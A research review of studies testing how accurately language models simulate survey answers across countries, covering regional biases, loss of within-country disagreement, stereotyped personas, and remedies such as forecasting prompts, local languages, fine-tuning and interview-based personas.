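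The models' predictions were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average. A standard regression, fitted to four-fifths of the sample and tested on the rest, was off by 1.37. Pataranutaporn and colleagues note that the largest gap between a model and the regression, 0.43 points, is comparable to the effect of losing a job or getting married. The regression learned from real answers to the same question, which the models never saw, so it is a fair comparison only for someone who already has survey data.

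All the models underestimated the differences between countries. After allowing for personal circumstances, average satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 point above it. Most of the models' estimates stayed within half a point of the American level, and Llama's within 0.2. The models missed the high satisfaction of Mexicans, Colombians and Peruvians, and most of the dissatisfaction of Ethiopians, Iraqis and Zimbabweans.

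Errors were larger in countries with lower incomes, less internet access and lower scores on the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines income, health and education. This would be expected if the models do worse on countries that contribute little text, but nobody measured the amount of text directly. Some of the pattern may instead come from who lives in those countries, because all the models were least accurate for people who rated their lives at 4 or below, and such people are probably more common in poor countries. After the researchers allowed for income, health and other personal characteristics, a link with development remained for GPT, Gemma and Llama but largely disappeared for Claude.

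Within less developed countries, life satisfaction rises more steeply with income than it does within richer ones. All four models predicted nearly the same slope for both groups, too shallow for poor countries and too steep for rich ones. They also overstated the importance of education and support for democracy, and understated the importance of how free people felt. An analyst who used such a model to predict how a poor country's public would react to losing income would probably underestimate the reaction. That inference is uncertain, though, because the survey compares different people at one time and doesn't follow the same people as their incomes change.

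Pataranutaporn and colleagues suspected that the models were relying on how words go together in text more than on how satisfaction actually varies. They tested this with facts that no model could have learned. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025), describes the procedure:

1. Invent two odd habits, such as listening to unicorn voices daily and having a dinosaur companion.
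2. Have an AI write fake research papers in which the first habit raises life satisfaction and the second lowers it, and put the papers in the prompt.
3. Write five further phrases that lead gradually from one to the other in meaning, including "hear messages from mythical beings" and "keep an ancient dragon as a pet".
4. Add one of the seven phrases to a real respondent's profile and have the model predict that person's satisfaction.

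The predictions of GPT, Gemma and Llama changed gradually along the whole series, although the papers covered only the two end points and a cautious reader would draw no conclusion from them about dragons. The slope reversed when the researchers swapped the two findings, and papers on unrelated subjects produced no slope. Claude's predictions moved in the same direction, but the change was too small to distinguish from no effect.

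This is good evidence that the models generalise by similarity of meaning, but weaker evidence that doing so causes their errors about Ethiopia or Peru. A person who had read that unicorn voices make people happy, and knew nothing else, might reasonably guess that messages from other mythical beings would help a little too. Generalising this way is a fault when better information exists and the model doesn't use it.

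In a final experiment, the researchers told Claude a fact that any specialist could have supplied, that life satisfaction in sub-Saharan Africa is usually lower than in most other regions. Claude had evidently not been applying this fact, since its earlier predictions put Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe level with the United States or above it. Once told, Claude placed all four below the United States, though still not as low as the real answers. Its predictions also changed for Latin America and other regions the researchers hadn't mentioned.

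### Iraqis who answer like Americans

*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026) compared nine open models with World Values Survey respondents in 59 countries on 160 questions, scoring how closely the spread of simulated answers matched the real one. Accuracy was higher for Australia, North America and Europe than for Middle Eastern countries such as Egypt, Jordan and Iraq. For most models, accuracy also rose with national income, internet use and the quality of government.

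On one question, over 95 per cent of Iraqis say they trust their family completely, compared with about 60 per cent of Americans. GLM-4-9B, the most accurate of the nine models, predicted around 40 per cent for both. On more than half of the questions, its simulated Iraqis answered more like real Americans than like real Iraqis. When asked in English to answer as a Jordanian and choose between freedom and security, Qwen2.5-72B always chose freedom, as 70 per cent of Americans do, although 90 per cent of Jordanians choose security.

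These answers resemble mirror imaging, although they come from a model's training rather than an analyst's assumptions. They also suggest another explanation for the higher scores of Western countries. If a model starts close to Western opinion and a country label changes its answers only slightly, it will look accurate for Australia without having learned anything particular about Australians. High accuracy for a country that resembles the default is therefore poor evidence that the persona prompt worked. Iraq and Jordan are better tests because their people's answers differ so much from the default.

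On average, accuracy varied less between countries than these examples suggest. The standard deviation across countries was between 3 and 5.5 per cent of the mean, depending on the model. Every model's accuracy was far from perfect even in the countries it simulated best.

### A question particular to Taiwan

Taiwan is rich and well documented, but its politics centre on whether to move towards independence or unification with China, a question with no close parallel in Europe or the United States. Ku and colleagues used a survey of 1,206 people taken after the 2024 elections. They gave three open models each person's demographic details and answers to 28 questions, along with the overall distribution of answers in the population. The models had to predict that person's answers to 14 other questions.

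The best model, Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters, was right 52.1 per cent of the time. Always choosing the most common answer would have been right 46.6 per cent of the time, and the prompt gave the model enough information to do that. A random forest, an ordinary statistical method that combines many decision trees, reached 58.3 per cent after training on about 960 of the respondents. A regression on demographic details alone reached only 47.0 per cent. The near-zero results for individuals in Europe are therefore partly due to the profiles, since age, education and similar facts reveal little about a person's opinions.

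The models did best on questions where party loyalty determines the answer. They correctly predicted which party a person thought would best improve welfare 67 per cent of the time, slightly better than the random forest. On independence or unification, measured from 0 to 10, their average accuracy was 23.3 per cent, compared with 56.1 per cent for the forest. The difficulty of matching an exact answer on an 11-point scale probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because it applied to both methods and the forest led by only about 10 points on two other questions with that scale.

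The models also had relevant information, including the person's national identity and views on the pace of unification and independence. Ku and colleagues tentatively suggest that safety training may make models hedge on such a sensitive subject. When they removed the training that makes models refuse requests, one model's score on the question fell from 28.2 to 18.6 per cent and another's rose from 12.0 to 18.5. The models were weakest on the question that matters most to anyone studying a conflict over Taiwan, and a good average across the survey would have hidden this weakness.

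### Larger and newer models

The widest comparison of models is Hu, Baumann and colleagues' *SimBench* (2026), which tests 45 of them on 20 sets of human responses from more than 130 countries. The post-trained models gave forecasts, stating what percentage of a group would choose each option. The score is roughly

S = 100 × (1 − model's error ÷ error of assuming all options equally popular),

where error is total variation distance, the measure that Grief-Albert and colleagues used. A perfect forecast scores 100, and one no better than assuming equal popularity scores 0. If that assumption is wrong by 0.30 and the model by 0.18, the score is 40.

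Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.8. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 scored about 34.5, most models scored under 20, and ten scored below zero. Larger models generally scored higher than smaller ones in the same family. Having a model reason at length before answering made almost no difference.

Claude scored 67.2 on American opinion questions, 47.8 on the Afrobarometer (African countries), 44.5 on the European Social Survey, and only 19.6 on the Latinobarómetro (Latin American countries). The American lead fits the other evidence, but Africa's slight lead over Europe does not. However, the surveys ask different questions, and each score treats everyone in a survey as one population, so a model could do well on the Afrobarometer as a whole and still be unable to tell Ghanaians from Kenyans.

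Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 and has been replaced by much stronger models, which there is some reason to expect will simulate people better. Across eight models, Hu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between the SimBench score and results on a demanding test of knowledge and reasoning. But *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) found that versions of GPT-5 averaged 59.9 on its own measure, compared with 57.0 for versions of GPT-4.1, and that smaller models often beat larger ones from the same company. That study did not compare countries. Qwen2.5-72B was one of the largest models that Jian and colleagues tested, and its accuracy varied the most across countries. Larger models may be more accurate on average without improving much for the countries they simulate worst.

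SimBench also tests choices, which are closer to a decision maker's work than opinions are. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 67.2 on American opinion but 5.5 on a set of choices between risky gambles.

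## Why do simulated populations lose variety or turn into stereotypes?

A simulated population can match a country's average answer and still be wrong about how much its people disagree, usually by showing too little disagreement. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) describes this as a consistent finding, along with the flattening or caricature of groups. Flattening means that simulated people or countries differ from one another less than real ones do, while caricature means that simulated groups differ more, usually along stereotyped lines. The same simulation can do both. If every simulated Kenyan gives one answer and every simulated German another, the people within each country are too alike and the two countries are too different.

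### How much disagreement survives within a country

Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, measured flattening with 10,000 answers that people in twelve countries had given to six World Values Survey questions. Each respondent became a persona of about 60 words, covering age, sex, country, religion, trust in others and general outlook. A model then had to give that person's answer as a single number. For each country and question, Ziaei calculated

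dispersion ratio = standard deviation of simulated answers ÷ standard deviation of human answers,

and averaged the results. A ratio of 1 is a match, and 0 means that every simulated person gave the same answer. Above 1, the simulated people disagree more than the real ones.

Ziaei followed one family of open models through its training, from the base model of Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) to Tulu 3, a set of models built on it. Tulu 3's developers published a version after each stage of post-training. For the last row of the table, Ziaei trained one of these versions further on people's answers to 15 other survey questions.

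| Version | Exact answers correct | Dispersion ratio, all countries | WEIRD countries | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After training on example answers | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After training on preferences | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Preference-trained version, plus survey answers | 57.9% | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

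The first stage of post-training halved the spread and raised accuracy by only 0.9 points. It also created a gap between WEIRD countries and the rest that the base model did not have. Part of the drop in spread may come from the prompt format, because the base model received its instructions as plain text and the others received theirs as a chat. The base model's ratio was also off, since its simulated people disagreed too much. But every post-trained model in the study had a ratio below 1, including GPT-4o (0.58) and Claude Opus 4 (0.60). Ziaei did not test the leading models of late 2026.

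The version trained on survey answers was the most accurate, and it kept 70 to 87 per cent of the spread in people's answers in the five WEIRD countries, but only 16 per cent in Ethiopia and 11 per cent in Nigeria. Its accuracy scores don't reveal this loss. It predicted Nigerians' answers correctly 60.9 per cent of the time and Americans' 53.1 per cent, because giving nearly everyone the same answer is usually correct where most people agree.

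On one question, respondents rated whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The model and GPT-4o both answered 1 for all 1,544 respondents, which was correct for 79 per cent of them. But the average answer was 3.44 in Kenya and 2.31 in Bangladesh, so the simulation left out a substantial minority who answered above 1. Losing the spread does little harm on another question, about how important family is, because almost everyone gives the same answer.

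Personas this short can't explain all the disagreement among real people. Ziaei estimated that a program that gave each persona the average answer of the people it describes would have a dispersion ratio of about 0.31 in Nigeria and 0.41 in the United States. The model's ratio was far below that in Nigeria and far above it in the United States (0.73). The model apparently underused the differences between Nigerian personas, while its simulated Americans varied more than their personas could justify. The low Nigerian ratio may exaggerate the model's failure, though. If Nigerians of every description most often answer 1, a model that gives each persona's most common answer will show no spread even if it understands the personas perfectly.

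Not all models show a clear gap between WEIRD and other countries. In Alibaba's 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5, the gap was at most 0.08, except in a version whose spread had collapsed in almost every country. Ziaei also had no measure of how much text each country contributes to the training data, so the link with underrepresentation is plausible but unproven.

### Why training for the likeliest answer removes minorities

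Suppose that 70 per cent of the people who fit a persona would answer yes and 30 per cent no, and that nothing in the persona indicates who is who. A program that always answers yes will be right 70 per cent of the time. One that answers yes at random 70 per cent of the time will be right in only

0.7² + 0.3² = 58 per cent

of cases. Representing the minority at its true size costs 12 points of accuracy, so any training that rewards correct individual answers tends to push the minority out. In Ziaei's data, always giving the commonest answer to each question would score 52.6 per cent, about the same as GPT-4o. Always giving the commonest answer in each country would score 63.2 per cent, which is higher than any of the models, with a dispersion ratio of zero.

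Ziaei produced this effect with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and receives a reward for each. Qwen received a larger reward for answers that were more common among real respondents in the same country. A model maximizes this reward by always giving the most common answer, not by matching the population's mix of answers. Accuracy rose from 38.4 to 47.5 per cent, and the dispersion ratio fell from 0.73 to 0.21.

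Wang and colleagues found flattening in all four models they compared with Americans. They attribute it to the way models learn to predict text, which they say rewards the more likely output. This explanation is incomplete. In pretraining, the penalty for each word is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. In the example above, a model that gives yes its true probability of 0.7 has an average penalty of 0.61, compared with 1.39 for a model that gives it 0.99. The model therefore does best by learning the true proportions. Ziaei's base model, which had only been through pretraining, showed no flattening, whereas all four of Wang and colleagues' models had received further training.

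The first stage of post-training uses the same penalty, so something else must explain that stage's effect on the spread. The training examples are probably the reason. They typically show one good reply to each question, and a model trained on them learns to favor a single reply to new questions too. Ziaei's results fit this explanation but do not test it.

### Why a higher temperature did not restore them

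Temperature is a setting that controls how often a model chooses less likely words. At 0 it always chooses the most likely word, and at 1 it draws from its own probabilities. A temperature of *T* replaces each probability *p* with *p*^(1/*T*) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Higher temperatures therefore make unlikely answers more common, but how common still depends on the probabilities the model learned in training. If 30 per cent of a population would give an answer but training has reduced its probability to 0.01, the model will give that answer 1 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1 and less than 4 per cent of the time at 1.4.

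Ziaei ran the main tests at a temperature of 0 and then raised it to 1 for two of the models trained on survey answers. In the most accurate one, 3.7 per cent of the answers changed and the dispersion ratio rose from 0.50 to 0.51. Wang and colleagues raised GPT-4's temperature to 1.4. Its replies began to turn into gibberish but were still less varied than people's on three of four measures.

The two models in Ziaei's temperature test were trained by direct preference optimisation on pairs of answers, with the respondent's own answer marked as better and somebody else's as worse. If 70 per cent of people say "yes", then "yes" is the better answer in 70 per cent of the pairs, but the training raises its odds far beyond 70 to 30. With the setting Ziaei used, a model trained until it could improve no further would multiply its original odds of "yes" by (0.7 ÷ 0.3)²⁰, or about 23 million. Real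 training stops long before that, but the calculation shows why such a model may have almost no minority answers left to sample.

Changing the prompt had mixed results. When Ziaei told GPT-4o to answer as a randomly drawn member of the matching population, at a temperature of 1, its ratio rose only from 0.61 to 0.68. In another test, GPT-4o estimated what percentage of such people would choose each answer, and a program drew each respondent's answer from those percentages. The ratio on wife-beating rose from 0 to 1.02, so GPT-4o had evidently learned that some people excuse it but did not express this when simulating one person at a time. But the method also produced too much disagreement about the importance of family, where the ratio reached 2.02, and it lowered accuracy by 12 points.

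Training on survey answers need not remove minority answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) trained four models to predict people's answers to three surveys, including part of the World Values Survey, without preference pairs or rewards. After about 3,000 examples, the median diversity of answers was within 10 per cent of the human level for every model and survey. This is expected, because the pretraining penalty favours true proportions. Ziaei also trained Qwen this way and found that its ratio fell slightly, from 0.73 to 0.68. That result is compatible with the 2026 study because Ziaei tested the model only at a temperature of 0, which hides any proportions it may have learned. However, a median close to the human level could still hide a country that lost as much variety as Ziaei's simulated Nigeria.

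Simulated answers can also easily be made more varied without becoming more accurate. When Ziaei had a smaller and much less accurate model answer 5 per cent of the questions, the ratio rose from 0.51 to 0.62 overall and from 0.13 to 0.36 in Nigeria. Random answers would also have raised it. A ratio near 1 means only that simulated people disagree about as much as real ones, and in the European test described earlier, nearly all the variation among simulated people in the same country was random.

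Simulations can also misrepresent how people combine views. According to *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Shi and Haupt found that simulated philosophers' answers to different questions were too closely correlated. A simulated parliament with this flaw could have the right numbers of hawks and economic liberals but nobody who combines the two in an unexpected way.

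### Flattening and caricature between countries

Models also misjudge how much countries differ from one another. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, propose a measure of this. They average the answers of all the countries to each question, giving every country equal weight. They then calculate how far each country's answers are from that average, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (the square of the distance that Durmus and colleagues used), and take the mean over all countries and questions. If CD is this mean,

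Cultural Divergence Preservation = CD of simulated answers ÷ CD of human answers.

The simulated countries are too alike if the measure is below 100 per cent and too different if it is above. The table applies the measure to a made-up yes/no question in two countries.

| | Country A answers yes | Country B answers yes | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 30% | 70% | 100% |
| Simulation with a smaller gap | 45% | 55% | about 6% |
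| Simulation with unanimous countries | 0% | 100% | about 1,030% |
| Simulation with the countries swapped | 70% | 30% | 100% |

In the second row, the gap between the countries has shrunk from 40 points to 10, a quarter of its original size. The measure falls to 6 per cent because it grows roughly with the square of each country's deviation from the average, and a quarter squared is about 6 per cent. The square root of a reported figure therefore gives a better idea of how much of the gap remains. The unanimous countries are an example of how flattening within countries can produce caricature between them. The swapped countries get a perfect score, even though the simulation has them backwards, because the measure ignores direction. Chae and colleagues acknowledge this and advise against using the measure as a general mark of quality.

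They tested four open models of 4 to 27 billion parameters on six World Values Survey questions in six countries, and on a 50-item personality test in three. For each country, they simulated 300 people in three ways:

| What the prompt contained | Preservation across models and surveys |
|---|---|
| Only that the person was born and lives in the country | 184–501% |
| A one-line persona from a general collection, assigned to the country and expanded into a profile | 44–99% |
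| A long profile covering work, personality, beliefs, social life and habits | 14–59% |

By the square-root rule, the country-only prompts made differences between countries about 1.4 to 2.2 times too large, while the long profiles shrank them to very roughly 40 to 80 per cent of their real size. The country-only prompts probably exaggerated the differences because all 300 simulated Kenyans received the same prompt, which differed from the Germans' prompt only in the country named. If the answers within each country cluster on one or two options, even a small difference between countries becomes a large one.

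The long profiles have the opposite problem because the program that wrote them drew beliefs, jobs and personalities from a fixed list without regard to country. Its Kenyans and Germans were therefore much the same apart from where they lived. Chae and colleagues concede that the flattening may come partly from this design rather than from the models. An analyst who adds invented details to make a persona more realistic can weaken the influence of country in the same way.

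The usual measures of accuracy can hide this. The long profiles matched the human answers within each country most closely in six of the eight combinations of model and survey, but had the lowest preservation of country differences in all eight. Giving all six countries in the World Values Survey test the average of their answers would erase every difference between them, yet the error would be only 9 per cent of the simulations' typical error. This is because, on these questions, countries differ from one another much less than the models differ from people. An analyst who chooses a prompting method by overall accuracy may therefore choose the one that is worst at reproducing differences between countries.

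### Stereotypes and outsiders' descriptions

Researchers have to compare answers country by country to see whether a model's errors run in a consistent direction. In *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, Zewail, Figueroa, Graham and Atari asked GPT models to estimate how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer a questionnaire on six moral values: care, equality, proportionality (reward according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. They compared the estimates with real answers to the same questionnaire. *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of people who gave those answers at 90,802.

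The models overestimated the overall importance of moral values to people in some Western countries, such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it for countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They also tended to overestimate the importance of care and underestimate that of purity. An analyst relying on these estimates would expect Moroccans to be less offended by a violation of purity than they are, and might misjudge their reaction to an insult to a holy place.

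Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* that the models' errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. To check whether using English caused the errors, Zewail and colleagues surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries in local languages and prompted the models in those languages. The models still underestimated non-Western moral concern. A second questionnaire, based on a different theory of morality and covering 63 countries, gave the same pattern. The main survey was online, so its respondents may be more educated and better connected than their compatriots. If that makes them more like Westerners, the models' true errors could be larger. The GPT models in the study (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o) are now old.

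The models in this study forecast averages without role-playing anyone, so the difficulty of role-play can't explain their errors. Atari suggests that the errors come from the training data and from the human feedback used to make chatbots acceptable. Münker (2025) also gave models a moral questionnaire for 19 cultural contexts, and concluded in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* that they fail to represent diverse moral frameworks.

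Persona prompts can produce stereotypes because, Wang and colleagues argue, naming a group tends to draw on what outsiders have written about it. When they asked GPT-4 to discuss immigration as a person with impaired vision, its answer described being unable to see the crowds at the border. On political questions, the four models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to group members' own answers in 27 of 48 comparisons for people with impaired vision and 32 of 48 for non-binary people, but in only 15 of 48 for White people. A simulated Iranian general could likewise explain a decision about fuel supplies by referring to martyrdom and ancient Persia because foreigners write about these things in connection with Iran.

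When the prompt used a name common among Black Americans, such as Darnell Pierre, instead of the label "Black man", the answers were often closer to those of Black participants. A possible reason is that people's names appear beside their writing more often than their race does. Using names helped less for White Americans, and it did not eliminate the problem for any group.

Outsiders' descriptions also flatten a group because they tend to repeat the same few things about it. GPT-4's non-binary personas often complained that people ignored their pronouns, while the real participants had more varied experiences and some used more than one set of pronouns. Across 100 replies to a question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically covered only three of the researchers' five answer categories. *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous* (2024) found that models make socially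 subordinate groups seem more alike than dominant ones, a bias people share. This might help explain why the simulated Nigerians in Ziaei's study lost so much more variety than the simulated British did, but nobody has traced that loss to the training texts.

### What an analyst loses when minorities disappear

The people who run a government are unusual members of their society. They wanted power, outlasted their rivals, and in many countries took personal risks that most people there would have refused. Suppose 5 per cent of a population would risk a war over a disputed province, but half of the leadership would, because the system promotes such people. A simulation that gives everyone the population's most common answer contains no one who would take the risk. An analyst using it then has no simulated hawk to question, and may not realise that one is missing.

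Sampling a model many times doesn't restore the lost variety, and it can mislead. Before the invasion of Kuwait, a model whose answers varied too little might have portrayed Saddam Hussein a hundred times as the cautious leader in the intelligence agencies' best estimate. An analyst could easily take that agreement as a sign of confidence, when it only shows that training has narrowed the model's answers. The analyst can prompt for a more ambitious Saddam, but models in war games have changed their play little even when prompted with extreme personalities.

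Flattening also matters when a model simulates a group of leaders. If it plays ten members of a general staff and all ten support the president, their agreement is weak evidence about the risk of a coup. Dissenters would be a minority, and the model may have left them out, as with the Kenyans who excuse wife-beating.

Simulated populations can also have too much variety, as Ziaei's base model did. An analyst using such a model would see simulated hawks and plotters who have no real counterparts. Even a simulation that reproduced a public's disagreements exactly would not show which minority had come to power. To determine that, the analyst needs evidence about how the country chooses its leaders and whom it has chosen.

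## Do better prompts, local languages or extra training close the gap?

Several remedies bring simulated publics closer to real ones, but the most effective remedies give the model answers from the population it is supposed to simulate. Analysts rarely have those answers for closed societies and hostile leaderships.

Newer models have not solved the problem by themselves. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) had GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimate how acceptable people in 90 societies find 150 everyday scenarios, such as flirting or reading a newspaper in a particular situation. The estimates varied less than half as much between societies as the actual ratings, which came from more than 25,000 people. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were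 stricter, with an average correlation of only 0.23 to 0.33.

### Different prompts and local languages

Changing the prompt is the easiest remedy because it needs no new human data. One option is to ask the model to forecast a person's answer instead of role-playing that person. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker et al., 2026) compared the two on 101 World Values Survey questions in 13 countries, using each country's survey language. It measured the gap between the model's answers and people's on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4's gap was 0.343 when it gave its own view in English, 0.313 when it role-played a person from the country, and 0.270 when it forecast that person's answer. Forecasting also beat role-play for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, but made no difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

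Forecasting improved results most for Jordan in three of the four models, and it also helped considerably for Egypt, India and China. Most of the improvement came on questions about religion, gender roles and work. Questions about democracy and trust in institutions, which matter more to a political analyst, remained difficult. The gaps look larger than they are because each model gave a single answer, which cannot match a population whose members disagree.

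Software can also search for better prompt wording. According to *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026), this can raise average agreement with survey answers while lowering it for particular countries. An analyst would therefore need to check the country of interest separately.

Prompting in the local language might help by drawing on what people in a culture write for one another instead of what foreigners write about them. When Wedgwood and colleagues changed only the language and named no country, agreement hardly changed. Eriksson and colleagues both named the society and used the language of its survey, for 16 societies and 30 scenarios. The average correlation rose by 0.04 to 0.12, depending on the model. The estimated differences between societies also grew but were still too small.

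Larger differences between societies are an improvement only if they match the real ones. Eriksson and colleagues checked this by asking models about four societies in each of four languages. With the added variation, two models matched the surveyed differences better than they did with English prompts, and the other two did not. Algeria and Saudi Arabia allowed a particularly clean comparison because people in both countries had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the models reproduced the difference between the two countries in either English or Arabic. Arabic may be too broad a cue, since hundreds of millions of people in many countries speak it.

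Results were no better for symptoms of depression. *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?* (2025) compared how models and people from different cultures express these symptoms. Local-language prompts improved agreement in 15 of 30 settings, with no significant gain overall.

### Locally trained models

The evidence that training a model for a particular region helps is mixed. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, had models predict the most common survey answer in Singaporean subgroups, such as Chinese Buddhists or Malays aged 25 to 34. Three of the seven small open models they tested were built for Southeast Asia, including both the best, SEA-LION (53.0 per cent correct), and the worst, Sailor2 (35.6 per cent). GPT-4.1, a general model that is now old, reached 57.4 per cent.

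Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, compared the values of more than 700 participants in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore with those of simulated people. Cultural and demographic personas improved the match for general, regional and culturally fine-tuned models, but all of them still matched the participants much less closely than a random subset of the participants did.

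The strongest general model may not be the best choice for every language. On *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), which tests knowledge rather than simulation, Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest average score but was not the best in 36 of 91 languages.

### Training on other countries' surveys

Fine-tuning on survey results changes the model itself. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, trained seven open models to predict what percentage of a country would choose each answer. For each question, the training reduced

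loss = Σ P(human) × log[P(human) ÷ P(model)],

where the sum runs over the answer options. The loss is zero only when the model's percentages equal the real ones. Unlike a reward for the commonest answer, it gives the model a reason to keep minorities in.

The training data covered 46 countries and 150 World Values Survey questions. Cao and colleagues tested the models on countries and questions left out of training, including eight African countries. They repeated the tests with a randomly chosen country in place of the right one. The table gives the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, scored as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so 1 is a perfect match.

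| Test | Before training | After training, wrong country named | After training, right country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| African countries, questions used in training | 0.650 | 0.826 | 0.881 |
| African countries, new questions | 0.589 | 0.751 | 0.783 |
| Training countries, new questions | 0.585 | 0.756 | 0.777 |
| Average of five tests | 0.613 | 0.786 | 0.823 |

The gains are large, and they extend to countries whose data was not used in the training. But on average about four-fifths of the improvement remained when the prompt named the wrong country, so the model had mainly learned how people in general spread their answers across the options. For new questions in Africa, naming the right country improved the score by only 0.03. Part of the gain also seems to come from repairing damage done by post-training, because the base version of the same model scored 0.765 before any survey training.

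The improvement carried over to a Pew Research Center survey, where the score rose from 0.617 to 0.767 in a varied group of ten countries. But Cao and colleagues found that the trained models still made countries too similar, and they advise against relying on such simulations yet.

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned their seven open models on survey answers from Singapore. Average accuracy rose from 45.0 to 62.4 per cent, and Sailor2 went from last place to first, at 72.0 per cent. The models were trained on religious and age groups separately, then tested on combinations of them, such as older Christians or young Muslims, using the same 214 questions. On 49 of those questions, every subgroup had the same most common answer. Much of the gain could therefore come from learning Singapore's usual answer to each question, without learning much about how its communities differ.

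The benefits were also uneven. Accuracy for Malays aged 55 to 64 started at 39.7 per cent, the second lowest of 13 combinations of age and ethnicity, and rose by 15.5 points, the smallest gain. Training raised the models' average win rate against GPT-4.1 by only 1.1 points when they answered in free text and another model compared the replies.

### Personas built from measured values

A persona usually consists of facts such as age and occupation, which say little about what someone believes. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, replaced these facts with values that real people had reported:

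1. Draw respondents from a country's World Values Survey sample and take their answers to the ten questions behind Inglehart and Welzel's cultural map.
2. Turn each answer into a sentence beginning with "You". Word it to discourage wider inferences, so that a sentence about opposing homosexuality doesn't make the model treat the person as conservative about everything.
3. Have the model answer a new question as each of these people, and record the probability it gives to each option.
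4. Average the probabilities to estimate the country's answers.

Researchers tested value personas, which describe a person's values in the prompt, with 12 models on ten countries and territories, most chosen because they lie at the edges of the map. These personas produced lower errors than country labels or demographic personas for most combinations of model and country. The largest improvements came in places such as Ghana that contribute little training text, which substantially narrowed their disadvantage relative to the United Kingdom. Once the prompt contained a person's values, naming the country added little.

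The simulated populations still showed too little disagreement. Raising the temperature spreads the answers out, but it also shifts their average. Suppose a model gives the answers 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 1, 18 and 81 per cent, an average of 2.80. Doubling the temperature lowers the average to 2.56, because the added variety can only go downwards. Abels and colleagues corrected for this by calculating

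new probability ∝ *p*^(1/*T*) × exp(*βr*),

where *r* is the value of the answer and *β* is whatever number restores the original average. They set the temperature *T* using people's answers to other questions. The calibrated spread was much closer to the human one, and the estimated averages stayed the same.

Some of the accuracy probably comes from test questions that nearly repeat information in the personas. The personas included how happy a person was and how important God was to them, while the test questions included life satisfaction and the importance of religion. This overlap is unlikely to explain all of the accuracy, because value personas beat country labels on most of the questions, which also covered confidence in the police and support for army rule.

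Such personas are much less certain to work outside questionnaires. In Yao and colleagues' study, participants also ranked the values that mattered to them in concrete situations, such as a family dispute. Their questionnaire answers correctly predicted which of two values they would rank higher only 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The study used a language model to translate between the two sets of values, which adds noise, but the result suggests that a leader's general values may be a poor predictor of which ones will prevail in a crisis.

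### Two-hour interviews

Interviews give a model far more information about a person than ten survey answers do. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. A model then read each transcript and answered a survey as that person. In the original 2024 results, which *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) recounts, the model reproduced people's answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people reproduced their own two weeks later.

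Park and colleagues have since rerun the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5 and added other kinds of personal data. The table gives the share of correct answers on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. The survey answers in the prompts did not include the one the model had to predict.

| Source of the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
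| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Even with a recent and very capable model, using demographic details was barely better than guessing the most common answer. Using the interview closed about half of the remaining gap between the model's accuracy and people's consistency with their own answers. Most of that benefit remained when the researchers randomly removed 80 per cent of the transcript, with accuracy at 67.1 per cent. Even a half-hour interview with a source might therefore be useful to an analyst.

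The same interviews did not help predict choices. Participants played five games with real money, deciding, for example, how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 when the model was given demographic details and 0.29 when it was given the interview and survey answers. Predicting the sample's average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. The simulated players made choices closer to the ones that would earn the most money than real players did.

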